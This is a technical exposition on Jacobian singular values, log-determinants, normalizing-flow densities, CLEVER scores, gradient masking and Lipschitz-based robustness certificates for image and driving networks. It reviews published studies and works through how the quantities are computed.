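For the second matrix in the table, s is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.01/0.0001 = 100, which is exact. With more outputs the bound soon becomes useless, because it substitutes s for every singular value except the largest. If a matrix with ten outputs has one singular value of 2, eight of 1 and one of 0.1, their product is 0.2 and the bound is 0.2/0.1⁹, or 200 million, although the largest singular value is only 2. With 1,000 outputs and the same pattern, the bound would exceed the true value by a factor of 10⁹⁹⁸.

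The constant ε can take the place of s, because σᵢ² + ε is never below ε. The bound becomes

σ₁² ≤ det(J Jᵀ + εI) / εᵐ⁻¹ − ε

With ε = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 100.5 for the second matrix, whose spectral norm is 100, but 15,000 for the fourth, whose spectral norm is 6.71. The bound is tight only if the other singular values are small compared with √ε.

For a network with two outputs there is a better way to use the determinant. Together with the Frobenius norm F, it fixes both singular values exactly:

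σ₁ = ½ [√(F² + 2eᴰ) + √(F² − 2eᴰ)]

For the fourth matrix, F² is 50 and eᴰ is 15, which gives 6.71. With only two outputs, though, computing the singular values directly is just as easy. Finding a lower bound on the smallest singular value when there are many outputs is generally no easier than finding the largest singular value, which is the one needed. The works below use volume to describe a network's geometry or to estimate density, and none offers a log-determinant as a robustness certificate.

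### Volume near decision boundaries

A low log-determinant may still tend to accompany a robust decision, even if it doesn't prove robustness. The best evidence comes from Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), who measured how volume changes between the image and a network's hidden features in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The Jacobian of the map from the 3,072 input values to the 512 features of the last hidden layer had full row rank, so they measured the change in volume by the product of its nonzero singular values.

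They then blended pairs of images pixel by pixel, such as a horse and a frog, and measured the volume factor along the way. It was small near the two photographs and peaked where the network's decision changed. This pattern was absent before training. The factor also rose near boundaries the network had misplaced, but not between correctly classified images of the same class. An ordinary ReLU network behaved similarly, although its volume factor is constant within each linear region and changes in steps.

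This finding concerns averages along a few lines and planes through image space, and blended images are not photographs. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say that studying only low-dimensional slices is perhaps their most important limitation. In a partial check, they found that ambiguous handwritten digits from a generative model had larger volume factors on average than clean ones. They leave open whether magnifying the boundary helps a classifier generalise, and note that it could also make the network too sensitive to small changes. They did not measure the distance from each image to its nearest boundary, so a volume factor could at most help to decide which images to examine first. The ratio of margin to gradient norm estimates that distance more directly.

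### From volume to probability density

Volume has a firmer connection with probability. If a one-dimensional network stretches the neighbourhood of some input by a factor of 10, the inputs in a short interval spread over an interval ten times as long. If the density of the outputs there is known, the density of the inputs is ten times that value.

A *normalizing flow* applies this rule in many dimensions. It is an invertible network F with as many outputs as inputs, trained so that its outputs follow a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density it assigns to an image is then

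log p(x) = log p_Z(F(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The determinant is the right quantity here because probability is spread over volume, and the total change in volume is what matters, whether the growth was in one direction or in all of them. In this formula, a low log-determinant lowers the density and so marks the input as unusual. It should not be read as a sign of stability.

Training a flow affects its stability indirectly. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) points out that maximising the log-determinant term of the likelihood pushes up all the singular values, especially the smallest, because the logarithm is steepest near zero. The Gaussian term counteracts this by penalising large outputs, which discourages large singular values. Both effects act only around the training data, and neither guarantees a bound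 that holds against an attacker.

The formula can fail away from the training data. Many flows use *affine coupling blocks*, which scale and shift one part of the input by amounts that depend on the other part. If the scaling factor is close to zero, the block maps distinct inputs so close together that the inverse cannot separate them after rounding. Behrmann and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from the outputs of Glow, a flow of this type trained on CIFAR-10. The errors were infinite for all of the pure noise images, 37.0% of a set of textures and 38.9% of tinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, so the densities computed for those images are meaningless. Residual Flow, whose design limits its Lipschitz constants, reconstructed every image with a finite error.

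### Unusual images with high likelihood

Rejecting images with low density is an unreliable way to detect inputs unlike the training data, because flows often assign such inputs higher density than images like those they were trained on. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) report in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a flow trained on pictures of clothing assigns higher density to handwritten digits. Flows trained on CIFAR-10 likewise assign higher density to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports the same problem for flows that transform the image continuously.

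Numerical failure cannot explain the SVHN result. In the reconstruction tests, Glow inverted every SVHN image, with a slightly smaller mean error than for CIFAR-10. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to flows learning mostly how neighbouring pixels relate to each other and little about what the picture shows. Changing the coupling layers to force the flow to use more of the image's content improved detection. They also suggested fitting the flow to features from a pretrained network instead of to pixels, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision* (2023) recounts.

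*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) describes two other prominent explanations. One is that flows give simpler images higher likelihood, a pattern that experiments had shown without revealing the mechanism. The other is that in many dimensions, a point can have high density without being typical. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away, so an input that maps close to the origin would be very unusual despite its very high density.

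The first explanation is worrying for a camera on an aircraft. Fog simplifies an image, so a flow might rate a foggy runway as more normal than a clear one.

### Density from a self-supervised encoder

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) claim in *Gaussian Embeddings* that some encoders contain a density even though they were not built as density models. They study the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. During training, a JEPA encoder receives two altered versions of the same image, and one term in the loss trains it to make its output for one version predictable from its output for the other. A second term keeps the outputs, called embeddings, from all becoming the same.

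The argument assumes that this second term makes the embeddings Gaussian. In many dimensions, a suitably scaled Gaussian is almost uniform over the surface of a sphere. If the embeddings are uniform while the images are not, the encoder must stretch the regions where images are common and compress those where they are rare. The product of the singular values of its Jacobian should then be proportional to the density of the images.

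An encoder has fewer outputs than inputs, so many images share an embedding, and the output density is an integral over all of them. Gaussian embeddings alone would determine the image density only up to a rescaling among images with the same embedding. Balestriero and colleagues resolve this with the first term of the loss, under which images that share an embedding should be altered versions of one original. The result is the *JEPA-SCORE*, the sum of the log singular values up to the rank of J. A high score indicates a typical image.

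The theorem holds at the optimum of training, which a real encoder only approaches. On synthetic data from a mixture of Gaussians, where the density is known, the correlation between the score and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. More training samples usually raised the correlation, but in 256 dimensions it fell from 0.82 with 512 samples to 0.76 with 4,096. An imperfectly trained encoder may also retain small singular values in directions it should ignore, and the logarithm gives those values a large weight.

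In some bird classes, the highest-scoring photographs showed birds in flight and the lowest-scoring ones showed them sitting. For one class, four encoders, including DINOv2, gave mostly the same images the highest and lowest scores. Images of galaxies, which were not in the encoders' training data, scored much lower than ImageNet photographs.

These tests concern which images are unusual. They did not measure how far a small perturbation moves an embedding, and the score would be misleading as a measure of stability. The encoder's log-determinant is lowest on galaxies, so treating a low value as a sign of robustness would imply that the encoder is most robust on the images least like its training data.

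Zavatone-Veth and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with the density reading. A pixel-by-pixel blend of a horse and a frog is a very improbable image, so an encoder that tracks density should compress volume there. But in an encoder trained with Barlow Twins, which also keeps embeddings from collapsing, they found that volume was largest in the middle of the blend, at the boundary that a simple classifier drew between the encoder's features. However, Barlow Twins may not produce embeddings close enough to Gaussian for the theorem to apply, and SimCLR, another self-supervised method, showed no clear pattern. Until someone computes both quantities on the same encoder and images, a high log-determinant could mean a typical image or an ambiguous one.

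Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, use the score to make an image generator produce rare pictures. Computing all the singular values at each step would take too long, so they use only about the ten largest. They show that the error has two parts, one from estimating those ten and one from discarding the rest, and that the second can be large even when the first is negligible. Ten were enough to steer the generator but may not be enough to estimate a density. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 images that the score ranks as rarest, 60% are birds, many of them ostriches, and 24% are aircraft, including stealth planes. These are plausible rare subjects, but this result also tests the score only as a measure of rarity.

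Separating galaxies from everyday photographs is also an easy test, because a detector can pass it by recognising which dataset an image comes from. The same thing happened with driving videos in *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), which measured novelty using the prediction errors of a model built on the video encoder V-JEPA 2, not a log-determinant. The novelty score reached an average precision of 0.89 when ordinary and novel clips came from different datasets, but 0.29, near chance, when both came from nuScenes. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.50 against a floor of 0.24, so the frozen embeddings did contain useful information. A convincing test of the JEPA-SCORE for a vehicle would need unusual and ordinary scenes from the same cameras and roads.

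### Unusual driving manoeuvres

A driving study from February 2026 comes closer to such a test, although its inputs are vehicle paths, not images. *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Guillen-Perez, 2026) models how people drive, given the map, the traffic and the lane they are heading for. The model, Deep-Flow, represents eight seconds of movement as 160 coordinates and compresses them to 12 numbers that retain over 99% of the variation.

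*Flow matching* trains a network to output a velocity v for every point z and time t, such that points drawn from a Gaussian at t = 0 drift along these velocities and arrive at t = 1 distributed like real manoeuvres. To score an observed manoeuvre z₁, the program follows the velocities backwards to a starting point z₀ and computes

log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ trace(∂v/∂z) dt

where p₀ is the Gaussian density. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, replaces the determinant because the flow moves in infinitesimal steps. One step of length dt has the Jacobian I + (∂v/∂z)dt, and the logarithm of its determinant is the trace times dt. The integral is thus the log-determinant of the whole journey. It has a minus sign because this flow runs from noise to data, the reverse of the direction in the earlier formula. With only 12 dimensions the program can compute the trace exactly, whereas models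 of whole images usually have to estimate it.

Guillen-Perez trained the model on 250,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it on 8,856 others. He had no labels for dangerous events, so he defined them as braking harder than 5 metres per second squared or turning faster than 1.5 radians per second. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random dangerous event gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, was 0.766. A hard-braking rule scored 0.682 and guessing would score 0.5.

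This is moderate evidence that the density identifies unusual manoeuvres. The figure measures agreement with two simple rules, but the paper's main claim is that the model detects manoeuvres that simple rules miss, such as illegal U-turns and cut corners. The paper supports that claim with examples found by inspection and gives no count.

Guillen-Perez also proposes a safety threshold. No dangerous event in the validation set had a log-likelihood above about 130, and Guillen-Perez describes such events as "mathematically prevented" from reaching that range. But nothing in the formula prevents a new dangerous manoeuvre from scoring higher. Ordinary driving forms two clusters, one near 165 and the other near 55, and the dangerous events lie around 50. A gate at 130 would therefore also stop much of the ordinary driving at complex junctions.

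The evaluation does not test whether a small error in the recorded path could change the score. Testing this would require a bound on how fast the log-likelihood changes with its input, which the log-determinant of the flow does not provide.

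## Computing these measures on full-size networks

A colour frame of 1080 by 1920 pixels has 6,220,800 input values. A network that turns it into a depth map with one distance per pixel has 2,073,600 outputs, so its Jacobian has about 1.3 × 10¹³ entries. At 4 bytes each, they would take up about 52 terabytes. A few products of the Jacobian with vectors are enough to compute or estimate every measure described so far, so no program needs to store the full matrix.

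### Products in place of entries

Automatic differentiation, which machine-learning libraries use for training, can compute two kinds of product. A *Jacobian-vector product* Jv is the first-order change in all outputs for one input perturbation v. The library carries v forward through the layers alongside the image, multiplying it by each layer's derivative in turn. A *vector-Jacobian product* uᵀJ is the gradient of one weighted sum of the outputs with respect to every input. The library computes it backwards from the output, so it must keep the intermediate values of the forward pass in memory. Either product takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one ordinary evaluation of the network, however many inputs and outputs there are.

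If u has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, uᵀJ is one row of J, so computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output. A network with ten outputs needs ten passes, even with six million inputs, and the wing camera's Jacobian needs two. The ten rows for the large frame occupy 249 megabytes, and a standard routine can then compute all ten singular values up to rounding. The depth network would need 2,073,600 passes, which would take eleven and a half hours for one frame at 50 passes a second.

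Automatic differentiation can return wrong derivatives at kinks. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero for every x, but a library that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns a derivative of −1 at x = 0. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) points out that such values can lie outside the Clarke Jacobian. A random input almost never hits a kink exactly, but an image with large areas at exactly zero might.

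### The largest singular values

Power iteration finds the spectral norm without computing any row of J:

1. Choose a random input vector v of length 1.
2. Compute w = Jv with a forward product. The length of w is the current estimate.
3. Compute z = Jᵀw with a backward product.
4. Divide z by its length, take the result as the new v, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which scales its component along each right singular vector by the square of the singular value, so v gradually turns toward the leading singular vector. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), starting from v = (1, 0), the first three estimates of the largest singular value are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, and the true value is 6.7082. The component along the second singular vector shrinks relative to the leading one by a factor of (σ₁/σ₂)² per round, which is 9 here. If the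 two largest singular values differ by 1%, the factor is only about 1.02 and the direction takes hundreds of rounds to settle, though the estimate comes within about 1% much sooner.

Every estimate is the length of Jv for some unit vector v, so none can exceed the spectral norm. Power iteration that stops before converging therefore underestimates the norm, and dividing the margin by this estimate gives a distance that is too large. The usual stopping rule, which Zhang and colleagues also use in their Fisher-information study, ends the loop when the relative change in the estimate falls below a threshold. This can happen long before convergence. Suppose the depth network's Jacobian had one singular value of 2 and all the others were 1, and the loop started with a random vector on the output side. Only about one part in two million of that vector's squared length would lie along the leading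 direction, so the first two estimates would both be 1.0000. A threshold of 0.01% would stop the loop at half the true value, although ten more rounds would have reached 2.00. Requiring a minimum number of rounds and trying several different starts reduce the risk of stopping too early. Zhang and colleagues start from the gradient for the most likely class, which is usually a better guess than a random vector.

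The *Lanczos method* finds several singular values from the same products by keeping every vector. It makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones and records how J Jᵀ acts on them in a small matrix that is nonzero only on the diagonal and next to it. The square roots of that matrix's largest eigenvalues estimate the largest singular values of J, again from below. For the depth network, each stored vector takes 8.3 megabytes, so 100 rounds take 0.83 gigabytes. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the method may then count one singular value several times. Repeating the step that makes the vectors perpendicular fixes this but takes some extra computation.

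*Randomised decomposition* is easier to run in parallel. To find k singular values, it multiplies J by slightly more than k random input vectors at once and finds perpendicular unit vectors Q that span the results. It then computes QᵀJ with backward products and decomposes that small matrix. The method is accurate when the remaining singular values are small, so it would suit Depth Anything V2 much better than the class embedding of DINOv2, because Depth Anything V2 has few dominant directions. Extra rounds of multiplication by J and Jᵀ reduce the error.

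### Random directions

Random sampling is a poor substitute for the iteration in high dimension, because even the largest response among many random perturbations falls far below the true maximum. A random unit vector in n dimensions has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along any given direction. For a single output of the wing camera, the largest slope among 1,000 random directions would typically be less than 1% of the gradient's length.

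Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic matrices. With 1,000 probes in 10,000 dimensions, the largest response fell short of the largest eigenvalue by between 97.2% and 99.8%. They call the method Hutchinson's algorithm, but Hutchinson's estimator averages the responses to find a trace and does not look for a maximum. Their remedy is to probe a smaller matrix with one row per class and the same nonzero eigenvalues. This cut the error to 13.9% for 10 classes, but it was still 60.8% for 100 classes and 73.9% for 1,000. (The accompanying text has the error falling as classes are added, which contradicts these figures.)

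When a network has few classes, there is no reason to estimate with power iteration, because direct decomposition of the Jacobian is faster. On synthetic matrices with 100,000 inputs and 10 classes, direct decomposition took 0.0016 seconds and power iteration took 0.0136. With 10,000 classes, direct decomposition took 30.3 seconds and power iteration took 1.35. These timings exclude the backward passes needed to compute the matrix for a real network.

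The error also depends on the kind of random vector. With Gaussian entries, the error for 10 classes fell from 32.1% with 10 probes to 9.7% with 10,000. With entries of ±1, it stayed between 54% and 62% however many probes Zhang and colleagues used, probably because their small test matrix was almost diagonal. On a diagonal matrix, every vector of ±1 entries gives exactly the average of the eigenvalues, so more probes cannot reduce the error. The same property makes these vectors excellent for estimating a trace.

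The squared Frobenius norm of J is the trace of J Jᵀ, so random probes can estimate it well. Hoffman and colleagues draw a vector v uniformly from the unit sphere in the space of the C outputs and compute vᵀJ with one backward pass. The average of C‖vᵀJ‖² over v is the squared Frobenius norm. One equation in their paper omits the factor C, although their algorithm includes it. For a ten-class network, using that equation would make the norm about 3.2 times too small.

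The error falls with the square root of the number of projections, so quadrupling the number halves the error. For the example matrix, whose Frobenius norm is 7.07, a single projection can give an estimate anywhere from 3.16 to 9.49. In training, such errors largely cancel over a batch. Hoffman and colleagues found that one projection per image in batches of 100 gave nearly the same classifier as the exact calculation. Training took 1.3 times as much computation as usual for a small digit classifier and about twice as much for ResNet-18. One projection is too few to judge a single image, but with ten outputs the exact calculation takes only ten passes.

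### Log-determinants

When a network has few outputs, the rows of J can be computed by backward passes, one per output. Multiplying J by its transpose gives the small *Gram matrix* J Jᵀ, which is then factored as LLᵀ with L lower triangular (the *Cholesky factorisation*). The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries. For the example matrix, the Gram matrix has rows (9, 12) and (12, 41), and the diagonal entries of L are 3 and 5, so the log-determinant is ln 3 + ln 5 = 2.71, as before. For VGG-16, which has 1,000 ImageNet classes, J takes up 0.6 gigabytes, and the 1,000 backward passes take most of the time.

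Multiplying J by its transpose loses precision because it squares the singular values. In single precision, those below roughly 1/3,000 of the largest are lost to rounding error. The logarithm gives small singular values a large weight, so losing them can make the total badly wrong. Sometimes the factorisation fails because it has to take the square root of a negative number. The failure is a useful warning, but adding ε to the diagonal tends to suppress it. Working in double precision or decomposing J directly is safer.

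The depth network's Gram matrix would itself take 17 terabytes. For such cases there is *stochastic Lanczos quadrature*, which rests on the identity log det A = trace(log A). Let A be J Jᵀ + εI, with m rows:

1. Draw a vector z of m entries, each +1 or −1 at random.
2. Run k rounds of the Lanczos method on A, starting from z/√m.
3. Find the eigenvalues θᵢ of the resulting small matrix and the first entry τᵢ of each of its unit eigenvectors, and compute m(τ₁² log θ₁ + … + τₖ² log θₖ).
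4. Average over several vectors z and halve the result.

Thirty vectors with 50 rounds each need 1,500 forward and 1,500 backward products, far fewer than two million. The random error falls with the square root of the number of vectors. Stopping at k rounds adds a second error, which is largest when many singular values are close to zero, where the logarithm is steepest. A smaller ε therefore requires more rounds. An error of only 0.001 per output also adds up to about 2,000 for the whole depth map, which could hide any difference between two images. Using the same random vectors for both images removes part of this error. Guillen-Perez considers trace estimators of this family too noisy for scoring manoeuvres, which is one reason his model uses 12 coordinates.

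### Networks without gradient access

A supplier may deliver a network that returns outputs but no gradients. One can still approximate a forward product with two evaluations:

Jv ≈ [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h

Backward products have no such shortcut, so power iteration is unavailable. Recovering the full Jacobian of the wing camera would take 432,000 evaluations, two per input. Random input directions need fewer evaluations and work for the Frobenius norm, but the alignment problem returns for the spectral norm. When Zhang and colleagues estimated their Fisher score this way for ResNet-18, the mean norm dropped from 5.95 to 0.0056 on a set of chest X-rays and from 0.73 to 0.0032 on CIFAR-100. They stress that the order of the two datasets stayed the same, but with only two datasets that would happen half the time by chance.

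If the step h is too large, the remainder of the first-order expansion distorts the result, and if it is too small, rounding does. For example, with the step of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues suggest, moving in a typical random direction across 216,000 inputs changes a score whose gradient has length 1 by about 0.000004 between the two evaluations. If the score is near 10, adjacent single-precision numbers are about 0.000001 apart, so the final rounding alone can cause an error of a fifth in the measured slope. If the network accepts only 8-bit images, rounding the pixels removes the step entirely, and the measured slope is zero.

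### Sampling a region with CLEVER

All of these methods describe J at one input, but a certificate needs an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant over a whole region. Applying the methods at many points in the region gives only a lower bound, because the largest norm among the sampled points cannot exceed the largest in the region.

CLEVER estimates a local Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a theorem that the decision cannot switch to a given rival class within a distance equal to the margin over that rival divided by the margin's local Lipschitz constant, provided this distance stays inside the region where the constant holds. The program draws a batch of random points from that region, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each and keeps the largest. It repeats this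 for many batches and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. Extreme value theory predicts this shape for the maxima of many bounded quantities, and the distribution's finite upper end serves as the estimate of the constant. A later test on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or 204,800 gradients for each image and rival class.

CLEVER's estimates are often accurate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that on small networks CLEVER scores came close to the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, which the verification program Reluplex can compute. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's Lipschitz estimates with those of a validated method and found them about 1% lower on average. But for a ReLU network with 3,000 neurons,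 CLEVER returned about 127 at one point in training and less than 4 at every other point. The validated method showed that the 127 was wrong. A sampled gradient should not exceed the true maximum, so the error probably came from the fit to the samples. CLEVER's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and a user cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network to round each pixel value up to one of 255 levels. The picture hardly changes, and the network stays about as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant. This is *gradient masking*,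 in which a defence makes gradients useless without making the decision more stable.

CLEVER's theory does not cover a staircase function, because its jumps mean it has no Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that a sample lands on one goes to zero. With many pixels, the ramps must be extremely narrow, because a single pixel on a ramp is enough to make the gradient nonzero. For 150,528 inputs, they would have to be narrower than the gaps between neighbouring single-precision numbers at most pixel values. This supports his second argument, that a steep ramp and a jump become indistinguishable on a digital computer. He adds that saturated sigmoid units can also have their gradients rounded to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

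Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They intend the score for designers who know how their network works. It uses the network's outputs before the softmax, so saturated probabilities do not affect it, and sampling many points helps it escape small flat spots. For a known staircase function, they apply the rounding on the forward pass and treat it as leaving the image unchanged on the backward pass. They tested two masking transformations on DenseNet-121 with 100 ImageNet images: a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour value, and JPEG compression. The CLEVER scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising.

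The surrogate gradient addresses gradient masking that the designer knows about, but it does not turn the score into a bound. It also ignores the jumps that rounding creates, so the score describes only the network after the rounding step, not the whole system that an attacker faces. For example, reducing 8 bits to 3 maps pixel values 0 to 31 to 0 and values 32 to 63 to 32. Raising a pixel from 31 to 32, the smallest possible change, therefore raises the network's input from 0 to 32.

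The same paper proposes a second-order version for networks with smooth activations. It replaces the largest gradient in the region with the gradient at x, of length b, and a bound a on the spectral norm of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, across the region. With a margin of γ, the distance is

[−b + √(b² + 2aγ)] / a

If γ is 2 and both a and b are 1, this formula gives a distance of 1.24. If the estimate of a is half the true value, the distance rises to 1.46. Weng and colleagues estimate a by running power iteration at sampled points, so stopping the iteration early or missing points inflates the distance. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with the least likely class as the rival, the original score averaged 0.057 and the new one 0.051, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a distance of 0.310. The attack's distance is only an upper bound on the true distance, so the scores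 could still be too high.

### How far sampling falls short

The shortfall can be measured only where the exact constant is known. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) introduced LipMIP, which computes this constant by mixed-integer optimisation. The paper also proves that even approximating the constant is hard in the worst case, so no fast estimator can be reliable on every network.

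Nazarov and colleagues used LipMIP to check two sampling methods. One draws points uniformly, and the other divides the region into boxes and samples more often from boxes where the largest norm found so far is high, the norms vary a lot or it has drawn few points. The second method also occasionally halves the most promising box. The networks had 784 inputs and distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. Each sampled value is the best of five runs.

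| Neurons in hidden layers | Samples | Exact constant | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 77.09 | 77.08 | 77.08 |
| 8, 8 | 10,000 | 79.25 | 79.02 | 79.02 |
| 20, 20 | 150,000 | 349.67 | 277.22 | 290.13 |

On the largest of these, uniform sampling underestimated the exact value by 20.7% and adaptive sampling by 17.0%. A radius computed from the adaptive estimate would be 21% too large. The exact calculation took 6 seconds, compared with 45 for adaptive sampling, but it lost this advantage on a network with three hidden layers of 8 neurons, where LipMIP had not finished after two minutes.

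For a network with five such layers, both sampling methods returned 94.15, and LipSDP, which computes upper bounds, returned 429.07. The exact constant is unknown and could lie anywhere between these figures, so they don't establish Nazarov and colleagues' conclusion that the upper bound is very loose. The agreement between the sampling methods is weak evidence that the constant is close to 94.15, since both can miss the same small area.

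Uniform sampling can miss the steepest part of a region, and camera images make this more likely. If that part fills a millionth of the region's volume, 20,000 samples miss it 98% of the time. In a 2-norm ball around a wing-camera image, fewer than one uniform sample in a billion lies within 99.99% of the radius, so nearly all samples fall in a thin shell at the boundary. The samples should at least be supplemented with the image itself and the points that an attack visits. Sampling can still show that a supposed upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant is wrong. If the Jacobian norm at any sampled point exceeds the bound, either the proof or the program behind it contains an error.

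## Why the Jacobian at one point is not a guarantee, and what would be

Sampling more points doesn't turn a slope into a certificate, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. An example with a single input shows what can go wrong and how a proof repairs it. Let the margin be

g(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 4 max(0, x − 0.5)

and let the image be x = 0. The margin there is 1 and falls by 0.5 per unit, so the first-order distance to the boundary is 1/0.5 = 2. At x = 0.5, however, a ReLU switches on and the slope becomes −4.5. The margin is 0.75 at that point and reaches zero at 0.5 + 0.75/4.5 = 0.667, a third of the estimate. The slope at x = 0 gives no warning of this. Replacing the 4 with 400 would leave that slope unchanged and bring the boundary in to 0.502.

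### A bound on the slope over a ball

A certificate needs a bound on the slope everywhere the perturbed input might go. Suppose L is a sound bound on the length of the margin's gradient throughout the ball of radius r around x, and let d be any perturbation no longer than r. The straight line from x to x + d stays inside the ball. By the mean value theorem, some point on that line has a gradient v with

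g(x + d) − g(x) = v·d

The right-hand side is at least −L‖d‖, so the margin stays positive as long as ‖d‖ is less than g(x)/L. Since L holds only inside the ball, the certified radius is

min(r, g(x)/L)

The extension to several rival classes and to the maximum norm is the same as for the first-order distance. The region must also be convex so that the line stays inside it.

The theorem still holds at kinks if v may be any element of the Clarke Jacobian. In the example, the Clarke Jacobian at x = 0.5 contains every slope from −4.5 to −0.5. These extremes are the slopes on either side of the kink, so the kink adds nothing steeper. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) uses this fact to show that the Lipschitz constant of a continuous piecewise linear network over a region is the largest Jacobian norm among its linear pieces there. Luo and colleagues state their version only for convex functions,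 which excludes most networks. For large networks, most algorithms compute only an upper bound on that largest norm.

In the example, a ball of radius 0.5 covers only the first piece, so L is 0.5 and the certified radius is min(0.5, 2) = 0.5. Any larger ball includes part of the second piece, which raises L to 4.5 and cuts the certified radius to 1/4.5 = 0.222. A program should therefore try several ball radii and keep the largest certified radius, since each one is valid independently of the others.

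The same argument applies to measurements, which have no margin. If the taxiing network's cross-track estimate has a slope of at most 0.5 metres per unit within a radius of 1.82, then shifting every pixel value by one 8-bit step moves the estimate by at most 0.91 metres.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the condition for a classifier in its most general form: a decision is safe if every pairwise margin is positive throughout the region. A slope bound is one way to prove this, but it can fail to certify a safe decision because it assumes that the margin falls at the steepest rate all the way to the boundary.

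### The factor of √2

Some programs bound the spectral norm of the Jacobian of all the scores and not the slope of the margin. The factor of √2 from the first-order distance converts one into the other. The margin's gradient is Jᵀe, where the vector e has 1 for the predicted class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. Since e has length √2,

‖∇g‖₂ ≤ √2 ‖J‖₂

If L bounds the spectral norm over the ball, the certified radius is therefore min(r, g(x)/(√2 L)). The factor of √2 is exact when the two scores change by equal and opposite amounts along the most sensitive direction.

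When the scores mostly rise and fall together, the conversion underestimates the radius far more. If the two rows of J are (10, 0) and (10, 1), the margin's gradient has length 1, but √2 times the spectral norm is about 20, so the resulting radius is about 20 times too small. To avoid this, one can add a final layer that subtracts one score from the other, then bound the slope of that single output.

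### Growing the ball

A single L applies the steepest slope in the ball even to the part of the path close to x. A sharper argument uses a separate bound for each distance. Let L(t) be a sound bound on the slope over the ball of radius t. On the way from x to x + d, the slope at distance t is at most L(t), so

g(x + d) ≥ g(x) − ∫₀^‖d‖ L(t) dt

and the certified radius is the distance at which the integral reaches g(x). In the example, the first 0.5 units use up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the margin. The remaining 0.75 lasts for another 0.75/4.5 = 0.167 units, which gives 0.667, the true distance.

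A program can compute L for only a few balls, and the result is still sound if the program applies each ball's bound to the whole shell between that ball and the previous one. With balls of radius 0.4 and 0.8, the first uses up 0.2 of the margin. At the second ball's bound of 4.5, the remaining 0.8 covers another 0.8/4.5 = 0.178 units, so the certified radius is 0.578. With more inputs, even the radius from the full integral is usually smaller than the true distance to the boundary, because the steepest gradient at each distance may lie in a different direction from the boundary.

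Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, get a similar improvement from an *anchored* Lipschitz constant, which compares x with every other point, whereas the ordinary constant compares all pairs of points. In the example, the anchored constant over the ball of radius 0.667 is 1.5, the average slope between the image and the boundary, and 1/1.5 is again 0.667. For the activation function tanh, the ordinary constant over all inputs is 1, but the constant anchored at x = 2 is below 0.582. Bounds anchored at MNIST test images were much lower on average than bounds for all inputs.

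### How far the linear map is exact

The ball of radius 0.5 in the example is the largest on which the margin is exactly linear. Such a ball exists around almost every input of a ReLU network, and its radius has a simple formula. Let z_j be the value that hidden unit j passes to its ReLU. Inside the linear region around x, z_j is an affine function of the input, so it reaches zero at a distance of |z_j| divided by the length of its gradient. The region ends where the first unit switches:

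distance to the edge = min over j of |z_j(x)| / ‖∇z_j(x)‖₂

In the example, the only hidden unit has z = −0.5 and a slope of 1, which gives an edge distance of 0.5. Within this distance, the gradient of g is constant, so the smaller of the edge distance and g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖ is a certified radius. Derivatives at a single image can therefore certify a radius, provided they include the derivatives of every hidden unit.

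Running backpropagation once for each hidden unit is too slow for training, so *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) computes all the gradients from forward passes. The method fixes the pattern of active units at x, which makes the network linear, then runs it on an all-zero input and on one input per dimension that is 1 in that dimension and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the all-zero result from each of the others gives the gradients. An MNIST image takes 785 such inputs, which can run in parallel, and an image from the wing camera would take 216,001.

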